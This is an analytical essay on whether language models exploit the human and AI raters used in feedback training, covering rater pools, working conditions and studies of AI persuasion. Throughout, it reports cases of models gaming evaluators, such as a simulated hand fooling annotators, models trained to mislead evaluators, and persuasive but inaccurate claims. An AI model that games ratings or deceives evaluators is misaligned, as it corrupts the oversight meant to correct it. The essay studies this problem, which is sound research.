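# Public Persuadability and the Raters Used in AI Feedback Training

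## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Companies build AI chatbots in two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the web. In feedback training, the developer collects ratings of the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. When people supply the ratings, feedback training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

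Some researchers worry about how pretraining and feedback training interact. Web text is full of attempts to persuade, including advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches and forum arguments. A model that predicts this text well has learned a good deal about what persuades people. Feedback training then rewards the model for pleasing people, and it may use what it has learned to get higher ratings than its answers deserve.

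A sceptic can reply with the mismatch argument, which holds that knowing how to persuade the public may be little use in persuading raters who follow set criteria. Many raters are contractors or specialists who work from written guidelines, often under time pressure. Sometimes the rater is another language model that scores answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

### From predicting text to winning ratings

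During pretraining, the model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody labels anything as persuasion, but if someone in a forum thread concedes after several arguments, a model that captures which arguments tend to precede a concession will predict that thread better than a model that doesn't.

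The resulting model can continue text, but that doesn't mean it answers questions well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

Developers begin by collecting judgments, typically by showing a rater a question with two answers and asking which is better. Comparisons are popular because judging an answer is much easier than writing one, a point Lambert makes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on RLHF. The rater may also record how much better the preferred answer is (Anthropic's early scale for its chatbot Claude had eight points and no tie), but almost everyone reduces this to a winner and a loser.

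The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments and can score far more answers than people could ever read. The standard link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two answers to the same question, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the reward model's scores for them, and $e$ is the constant 2.718… The chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is one point, and about 88% when it is two. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

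Everything that influenced a rater's choice ends up in that one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and even the interface. The formula has no term for whether the rater had a good reason, so if raters tend to prefer confident answers, right or wrong, a well-fitted reward model will also score confident answers higher.

Finally, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from what the starting model would have written.

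In this standard setup, the main model trains against a prediction of the raters, and the prediction can be poor. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how models that stand in for human preferences handle biases such as flattery, padding and vagueness. Across those biases, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) also point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers build reward models on top of pretrained language models, which bring their own problems. This matters for the mismatch argument because even if the human raters resist a tactic that is common in web text, the reward model that replaces them during training may not.

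### Doomimir and Simplicia

The dispute over what pretraining does to this process comes from a series of comic dialogues by the blogger Zack M. Davis. In them, Doomimir is sure that advanced AI will end in disaster and Simplicia isn't. The first was *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, but the dispute over raters arose from a later one, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, from 2024.

Davis wrote both characters, Simplicia and Doomimir, in the posts. In the comments under "Shoggoths", the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote as Doomimir and Davis answered as Simplicia. Wentworth warned that the character's views, especially the harsh parts, were not all Wentworth's own. In a later review of the sequel, *The Standard Analogy*, Davis accepted that Simplicia's position there was Davis's own, more so than in the other instalments.

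In "Shoggoths", Simplicia asks why biased ratings should do much harm, since neural networks tolerate bad labels well. An image classifier trained on handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one still performs well, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The post breaks off before Doomimir replies, but in the comments Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, answers that raters' errors are systematic. Random mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, but if most raters share a weakness for confident prose, the wrong label is the most common one and the reward model learns it.

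Simplicia's defence is that most of a language model's abilities come from imitating human text in pretraining, and feedback training only steers them. *The Standard Analogy* adds that real training runs reinforce answers that already earned reward, often with a penalty that becomes enormous for outputs the starting model would almost never produce. On this view, an unconstrained search for whatever makes people press a thumbs-up button would be terrifying, but nobody trains language models that way. In the comments, Davis offered some evidence from a 2020 experiment on text summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. As the experimenters relaxed the penalty, letting the model move further from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell.

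Wentworth drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The internet is full of examples of people misjudging things in predictable ways, so a model that stays close to internet text also stays close to ways of exploiting raters, and pretraining probably makes the exploitation easier. The summary experiment also used human ratings as its standard, so it could show that the reward model diverged from the raters, but not that the raters were wrong.

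Both sides have a point, and I think they disagree mostly because they have different behaviours in mind. The effect of a penalty for moving away from the starting model depends on a behaviour's base rate, meaning how often it appears before feedback training begins. The penalty restrains behaviours that the starting model rarely shows, but it does much less about flattery or unfounded confidence if that model already produces plenty of both.

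An exchange between Davis and Wentworth comes close to stating the mismatch argument. Davis asked why models don't bribe or threaten their raters, given that GPT-4 was clever enough to think of it. Wentworth replied that it wouldn't work, because the rater knows that the model can't pay or hurt anyone. Bribes and threats appear throughout human writing, but they fail on raters because of the raters' situation. Wentworth suggested that raters might instead reward a falsehood that they themselves believe, or detailed citations that they have no time to check, but the general public has those weaknesses too.

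### The premises

The mismatch argument has no single author. In its plainest form it runs:

1. Pretraining teaches a model what persuades the general public.
2. Raters differ from the general public.
3. Tactics that work on one group fail on the other.
4. So what a model learned in pretraining gives it little help against its raters.

The nearest published statement comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, who trained models on simulated users' approval and then asked how far their results would carry over to paid annotators. They consider annotators harder to game in one important respect. The model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it cannot tailor an answer to that person's quirks, and only tactics that work on average across the whole pool will pay. (They make an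 exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, since the conversation gives information about them away.)

That is a narrower claim than the mismatch argument. It depends on the rater being anonymous, and a rater whom the developer picked at random from the public would be just as anonymous. Williams and colleagues also do not reach the sceptic's conclusion. They expect many of their findings about users to apply to annotators and AI graders too, because both see only part of what the model did and have limited judgment. Lambert considers transfer in the other direction, and lists as an open question whether labels that people produce at work transfer to end users at all.

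For the conclusion to follow, premise 1 must say that pretraining teaches *only*, or at least mainly, what persuades the public. Web text also contains marking schemes, referee reports, code reviews and model exam answers, along with advice on how to please graders. A model could learn a lot from that material about how to satisfy someone who grades with a checklist. If so, premises 1 to 3 could all be true as written and the conclusion false.

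Premise 3 has a different problem, because it must hold for nearly every tactic. Suppose ten tactics work on the public and eight of them fail on raters. Feedback training selects for what works on raters, so it would drop those eight and reinforce the other two. The average rate of transfer therefore matters less than whether any effective tactic transfers at all.

### A smaller head start, or no exploitation?

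"Little help" can mean two things. On the weak reading, the model starts feedback training with a smaller advantage than feared, because fewer of its early answers contain anything that would fool a rater. Exploitation then takes longer to appear or stays milder. On the strong reading, the model won't exploit its raters at all.

The premises support the weak reading at most. Ratings contain information about raters, and training extracts it by trial and error, which requires no knowledge of the public. Suppose raters like bulleted lists, but the model starts training without that information. It will still produce a list occasionally, the raters will score it highly, and training will make lists more frequent.

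Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand whose developers trained it on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on a flat screen the annotators couldn't tell this from a grasp. The hand fooled its raters without having learned from any examples of human persuasion. To reach the strong conclusion, a sceptic would also have to assume that feedback training cannot by itself produce behaviour that works on raters. I don't see a good general reason to believe that.

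The weak conclusion is still useful if it is true. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so it may never reinforce a tactic that the model very rarely uses.

### Persuasion and approval

The argument also shifts from persuasion in Premise 1 to approval in the conclusion. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does about an issue, while approval means getting a high rating, whether or not the rater's beliefs change. An answer can easily achieve one without the other. For example, an answer that echoes a rater's existing politics may score well without changing any belief, and one that completely convinces the rater may lose marks because the guidelines forbid taking sides.

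Some ratings may not rest on a belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without holding any real opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in front of them. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If a rater has no settled view, a model can influence the rating by supplying the right cue, without having to change the rater's mind.

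This partly helps the sceptic, because research on shifting public attitudes to immigration, for example, may tell us little about how someone grades a chatbot's answer. But I suspect it hurts the sceptic more. Approval is usually easier to win than a change of attitude, since the answer only has to look good while the rater is reading it. Casper and colleagues note that models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better feedback. So even proof that the public is hard to persuade about politics would not show that good ratings are hard to win.

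### What evidence would bear on each premise?

Evaluating premise 1 requires knowing how well models persuade ordinary people and when they acquire that skill. The natural test is to compare a pretrained model with the same model after feedback training. If most of the persuasiveness appears only after feedback training, pretraining gives models less of a head start than either side assumes.

Premise 2 depends on hiring and instructions, which developers control. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices they face, including whether annotators should represent the wider population and whether to remove people who too often give unexpected answers. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's early raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that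 working conditions can also change what the same person rewards. But companies also ask their own users to choose between two answers, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, and to that extent the public is doing the rating. Demographic differences between hired raters and the public also don't establish a difference in gullibility, since both groups may fall for the same made-up citation.

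Premise 3 is therefore the one to test directly. Ideally, an experimenter would show the same answers, with and without a given tactic, to members of the public and to hired raters working under real guidelines, then record both groups' ratings and beliefs. Without such an experiment, the next best option is to compare separate studies one tactic at a time.

The strong conclusion is easier to test, because a single clear case of training that teaches a model to fool its evaluators counts against it. Wen and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on an imperfect reward taught their model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When they rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the imperfect reward.

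That result doesn't settle the weak conclusion, because it doesn't separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in feedback training. Separating them would require pretraining two models, one of them on text with most of the persuasion filtered out, then training both on the same raters' judgments to see which starts exploiting the raters sooner. That would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to measure how often the model uses each tactic before feedback training and check whether the common tactics are also the ones that raters reward.

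## Who rates AI answers, and under what conditions?

Hired raters differ from the general public (premise 2 of the mismatch argument), but more because of the job than because of who they are. Most are freelancers or contract workers who judge answers to questions someone else asked. A company tests them, gives them written criteria, times them and checks their ratings. Some of these conditions should make raters harder to fool, and others easier. The conditions have also changed a lot since 2022.

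### The early pools

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes OpenAI's raters. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Applicants ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive text, and the rough pass mark was 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers marked these replies out of seven, with a rough pass mark of six. Successful applicants got detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

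Of the 19 OpenAI screened raters who answered an anonymous survey, 17 had a degree and 14 were under 35, so the group was not a cross-section of any country. But it isn't clear that the screening made them unusual judges. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

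Raters' instructions are more revealing than their demographics. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Even then, it advised labellers in borderline cases to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater who follows that advice is trying to judge as an ordinary customer would, so guidelines can also make raters' judgments more like the public's.

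Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI turned each ranking into comparisons between every pair of answers. Ranking $n$ answers gives $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 36 for nine answers. If a labeller ranks a slick but wrong answer first out of nine, that answer wins eight comparisons.

Anthropic screened and instructed its raters less. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from Upwork. They spot-checked the workers' writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected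 by chance.

At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. That weakens the reassurance Williams and colleagues drew from raters' anonymity, because in a pool of 20 people, the tastes of two or three can move the average noticeably.

The two companies also gave their raters different roles. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged answers to strangers' requests and had to guess what the stranger wanted. Anthropic's workers chatted with the model, chose between two replies to their own message, and continued from the one they preferred. This made them much more like users, and it meant a reply could flatter the person scoring it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating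 the roles is awkward in a long conversation, because the writer would have to wait for someone else's rating before every turn.

Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but it didn't expect much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Anyone can test a link in a few seconds, without expertise, so difficulty can't explain this preference. Pay may be part of the explanation, because most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where workers typically earn by the task and so earn nothing extra for checking links.

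### Google's contractors

Since then, outsourcing firms have built much larger workforces. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian report by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that paid generalist raters from $16 an hour and "super raters" from $21. The super raters included small groups with specialist knowledge. Most of the early recruits had been teachers, and others were writers or held doctorates in physics. The team grew from 25 super raters in 2023 to almost 2,000, mostly in the US, before layoffs reduced the combined number of generalists and super raters to about 1,500. Google also uses other suppliers, and The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten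 contractors.

One worker told Bansal that a typical task had a prompt and two answers. The rater chose the answer that better fitted the guidelines and marked any violations, including on factuality (whether the answer was true) and groundedness (whether it cited accurate sources). A sceptic about rater exploitation would want raters to check these things.

But raters have little time to answer them. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, which had to cover reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each. If a task has two such responses, reading them at an ordinary pace takes around four minutes, which leaves 11. If they contain 30 checkable claims in total, the rater has 22 seconds to check each one and no time to write up the result. Raters therefore have to choose which claims to check, and a model benefits when its false claims look like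 ones that don't need checking.

Managers sometimes pushed in the same direction. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who had less than a week of training, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Supervisors then complained that a task had taken an hour, and two months later one said to "just get the numbers done". The worker who described the typical task also said that the guidelines changed too fast for consistent enforcement. Some of this may be ordinary calibration. Lambert says that in the first weeks of a typical data contract, the developer and the supplier refine the task and expect to throw out more of the early batches. Still, if the written criteria keep changing, the raters' own tastes may be the most stable influence on the data.

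In December 2024, Google also stopped letting GlobalLogic's raters skip tasks on subjects they didn't understand. Under the old guideline, reported by TechCrunch and quoted in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), raters were to skip tasks if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or maths. Under the new one, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they lacked. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background faced with a niche question about cardiology. The practice was still causing unease when Bansal wrote, and one super rater described having to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics with "no knowledge"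 of either.

Google told TechCrunch that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is fair, since a rater can judge whether a cardiology answer is readable without knowing any cardiology. But if the raters' notes are lost when the developer combines these ratings with everyone else's, a judgment about style counts as a judgment about the whole answer.

Google also told the Guardian that the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is true, GlobalLogic's raters evaluate models but play no part in feedback training. Their ratings could still matter if Google compares several versions of a model and releases the one that raters like best, but this would influence the model much less than training on their ratings would. Picking one version out of eight is a single decision, while Anthropic's 2022 datasets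 contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone.

Ten interviews can't show how common these conditions are, and unhappy workers have more reason to talk to a journalist. In OpenAI's 2022 survey, all 19 respondents agreed that their instructions were clear. But similar complaints come from elsewhere in the industry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, has sections on time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. *I spent 18 months training generative AI*, an anonymous 2025 article in The Spinoff, describes instructions that changed constantly and without warning at another large supplier, where the writer mostly composed prompts and model answers.

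### Experts and their rubrics

The best-paid work has moved from choosing between two answers to grading with detailed rubrics. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pays lawyers, doctors and financial consultants by the hour. According to Fortune (2026), it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the US. Applicants take an AI interview tailored to their field, which Mercor's staff review. Contractors use the rubrics to grade an AI's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief.

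Some of them also write the rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing the bar exam for lawyers, since developers use the rubrics both to teach models and to evaluate them. A lawyer who writes criteria for a good brief has an advantage over someone choosing between two briefs, because the lawyer can write the criteria before the model answers, without being swayed or confused by the answer. The answer can still mislead whoever applies the rubric, which may be a different contractor or an AI grader.

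"Expert" covers a wide range of workers, judging by their pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for people with strong credentials. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance. At Volga Partners, the median for the same category was $24, barely more than Google's super raters earned. A developer that buys "expert" ratings may be getting a senior specialist's judgment or something much closer to generalist work.

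### Users and AI graders

Ordinary users also rate answers, by clicking thumbs-up buttons or choosing between two answers. Lambert notes that products differ in whether they use those choices to train later models or only to compare existing ones. Premise 2 is false for any choices used in training.

AI graders are replacing some human raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that early studies found AI feedback roughly matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks and cost much less. When about 200 Google contractors lost their jobs in September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that an AI model for rating answers was in development, though it was unclear whether the model was ready to take over. Some workers feared that they were training their replacement, while many attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay.

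AI may also be replacing some human judgment unofficially. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI's paid trainers cheated by using AI. If a rater pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer has paid for human judgment but received an AI grader's, without choosing the grader or its instructions.

Lambert says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so any claim an outsider makes about "the raters" of a current chatbot is partly a guess about who they are.

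### Quality control

Suppliers and developers first check hired raters with entry tests. Once a rater is at work, the company may slip in tasks it already has answers for, known as gold-standard tasks, or give the same task to several people and measure how often they agree. Reviewers may also audit finished work.

These checks can change how people judge. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, used 70 full-time crowdworkers from a commercial supplier. The researchers inspected batches of labels and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. This is good evidence for premise 2, since the workers ended up applying a standard they hadn't brought with them.

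Agreement with researchers is weaker evidence that trained raters are hard to fool. Researchers can define what counts as harmful for their own dataset, so a rater who matches them on that question is close to being right. Definitions don't settle factual questions, such as whether a drug interacts with grapefruit juice, so agreement on those helps only if the people who agree have checked the answer.

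Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer because of an impressive citation that turns out to be invented. A rater who falls for it will agree with about 70% of colleagues, while one who looks up the citation and rejects the answer will agree with only 30% and look like the worse worker. If the company drops people with low agreement, it will tend to lose the raters who check citations, the ones it most needs. This could happen in practice, because selecting for agreement is standard advice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes keeping the labellers who agree most with researchers and promoting a group that performs well, such as those with high agreement, to "super raters".

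Gold-standard tasks avoid this problem if whoever wrote the answer key did the checking. If the key marks the invented citation as a fault, the careful rater scores well even when other raters disagree. But a key can only cover faults its author spotted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that testing raters against the developer's answers makes sense when the raters' job is to extend the developer's judgment. If the aim is to find out what the wider population prefers, the same test filters out the information the developer wanted.

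When two raters at GlobalLogic disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and one worker told Bansal that the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in the article, thinks that working together can improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. A rater who has found a real error can win such an argument by showing the evidence, but will find it easier to give in if they only suspect an error and have 15 minutes.

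Raters are also expected to work quickly. A team leader told the writer in The Spinoff that the company was happy with the quality of the work but not its pace, and that workers weren't supposed to use all the time they had. On later projects the company paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and about $14 an hour after that. Workers who took extra time to check an answer therefore earned a little over half the normal rate for that time, and those who ran out of time altogether earned nothing for the task.

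### Protection and exposure

The table shows typical conditions for each kind of rater, though individual projects vary widely.

| Rater | Instructions | Time | Ability to check | Personal stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist contractor | Long guidelines, sometimes changing mid-project | Often minutes, on a timer | Can search the web, but may not know the subject | Didn't ask the question; pay depends on passing review |
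| Expert | Detailed rubrics, sometimes self-written | Minutes to hours, often with targets | Good within the field, if the task stays inside it | Didn't ask the question; pay depends on passing review |
| User | Usually none | No set limit, but no pay for checking | Varies; may discover errors only after rating | Asked the question and may act on the answer |
| AI grader | A rubric or a set of principles | Seconds, without fatigue | Own training, plus any sources or tools the developer supplies | None |

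The last column offers the strongest support for the sceptic's view. A user who asks for an opinion on their business plan may want to hear that it is brilliant, but a contractor who reads the same exchange is not the person being complimented. The same should hold for appeals to the user's politics or loneliness. This protection is incomplete, because a contractor instructed to reward helpfulness may rate a flattering answer higher on the grounds that the user would like it. It also disappears when raters chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did.

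Written criteria also help by making raters think about accuracy when they might otherwise pick the answer they enjoyed reading. They work best against tactics the developer has already noticed. Lambert observes that developers often don't think to give raters criteria that cover biases such as sycophancy.

However, distance from the question can also make an answer harder to check. People who ask about their own town, illness or computer program often know part of the answer already and may find out the rest by acting on it. A contractor usually has neither advantage, and one who also has a deadline and isn't allowed to skip unfamiliar subjects may be easier to mislead about facts than the person who asked. Whether expertise makes up for this is a separate empirical question, but it can do so only when experts rate answers in their own field.

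Premise 2 is therefore true, but it does not establish whether raters are easier or harder to persuade than users. A compliment should work less well on a hired rater than on the user it was meant for, while an invented citation on an unfamiliar subject could easily work better.

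## What persuades the general public?

According to premise 1 of the mismatch argument, pretraining teaches a model how to persuade ordinary people. If so, the model should be able to do it on request. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then answered the same questions again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, was about 9 points in the average condition.

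### Facts and rhetoric

The experimenters randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described particular strategies. The table gives each strategy's effect relative to the basic prompt, averaged over the experiments, and the number of checkable claims per conversation in the last experiment. The figures come from the supplement to the journal version by Hackenburg and colleagues.

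| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect relative to basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue in the style of UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
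| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the stance to the audience's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although political psychologists have studied both as ways of reaching people who supposedly don't respond to facts.

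The successful strategies mostly had a higher claim density, meaning more checkable factual claims per conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion on average, but the gain per claim seems to shrink as the number of claims grows. In a part of the first experiment that used only GPT-4o, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.65 more points of persuasion, or 0.41 points per claim. In the last experiment, which used several models, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims but only 2.8 more points, or 0.16 per claim.

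The kind of claim probably matters too. In the last experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly as many claims as the debate prompt but was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt. Perhaps many of its claims were about who agreed with the stance rather than whether the stance was right.

People also say that facts persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) analyses comments from people who had discussed a conspiracy belief with an AI. The great majority of those whose belief weakened credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, while far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People don't always know what changed their minds, but here their explanations fit the experimental results.

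Personalisation made little difference. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, age and party, added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. Williams and colleagues argued that a model can't tailor its answers to an anonymous rater. That is one of the sceptic's better points, but these experiments weaken it, because tailoring added little even when the model had the data.

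Models without the data could still respond to what participants said, which a model can't do with a rater who only compares finished answers. But even without any back-and-forth, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o still moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of what a conversation achieved.

### More claims, fewer of them true

Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims, and its scores closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt, and for Grok-3 it fell from 73% to 45%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, and about 30%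 of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

Falsehoods don't seem to have been more persuasive than facts. When the experimenters told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to supply dozens of facts runs out of ones it can state reliably and starts making errors.

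If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, training a model on people's reactions is a problem. Rewarding persuasion would not favor true claims over false ones, and the model may run out of true claims first.

### How much comes from pretraining?

The same experiments allow a rough version of the before-and-after comparison that premise 1 requires. The experimenters taught several openly available pretrained models to hold a conversation by having them imitate 100,000 ordinary dialogues, without any feedback training. They also tested models that had been through their developers' full post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and usually includes feedback training.

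One pretrained model, Qwen1.5-72B, was tested both with the imitation training alone and with its developer's post-training. The first version moved opinion by 6.3 points, nearly three-quarters of the second version's 8.7. The imitation training can't explain much of this, because the smallest Qwen model had the same training and moved opinion by only 1.2 points. Among the models that had only this imitation training, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with another 1.83 points.

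This is good evidence that persuasiveness comes largely from pretraining, but not that pretraining teaches models much about the public. Larger models also know more facts and write better. If models persuade by packing in relevant facts, they may need little insight into their audience, and their knowledge of facts isn't specific to any one audience.

Apparently, the models also didn't reliably choose the best strategy themselves, though they could carry it out when told to. Under the basic prompt in the last experiment, they made only about four claims per conversation. The mega prompt allowed them to rely on information alone, but they still made fewer claims and persuaded less than under the information prompt. This gives the sceptic some support, since a model that doesn't pick the best tactic for the public may not pick the best one for raters either.

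However, selecting replies based on people's reactions can move a model towards that strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues did not significantly increase persuasion.

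The reward model was used to choose replies that would change people's opinions, rather than replies they would rate highly, and the chatbot itself wasn't retrained. The gain was much smaller, at 0.6 points, for models that developers had already post-trained. Developers' own training can have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The experimenters believed the two versions were the same size and attributed the difference to post-training, though they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

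### Debaters and canvassers

If claim density increases persuasion so much, AI should have an advantage over people, who can't type or recall facts as quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised in November) compared the two. Participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The AI had instructions to use the information strategy.

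AI beat randomly chosen crowdworkers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, they made about 54% more claims per conversation but still finished 4.1 points behind.

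The experimenters then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

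Slowing the AI changed the speed of its responses, their length and the number of claims they made all at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But in a statistical model that included both claim count and word count, claim count was more strongly associated with persuasion.

Participants also rated their partners, and these ratings are closer to a measure of approval than a change in political opinion is. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much participants felt they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings for feeling understood by only about 7. Participants were almost unable to detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling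 that one had learned a lot.

Most of the persuasion had worn off by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading offers developers little protection, since raters submit their judgments within minutes or hours.

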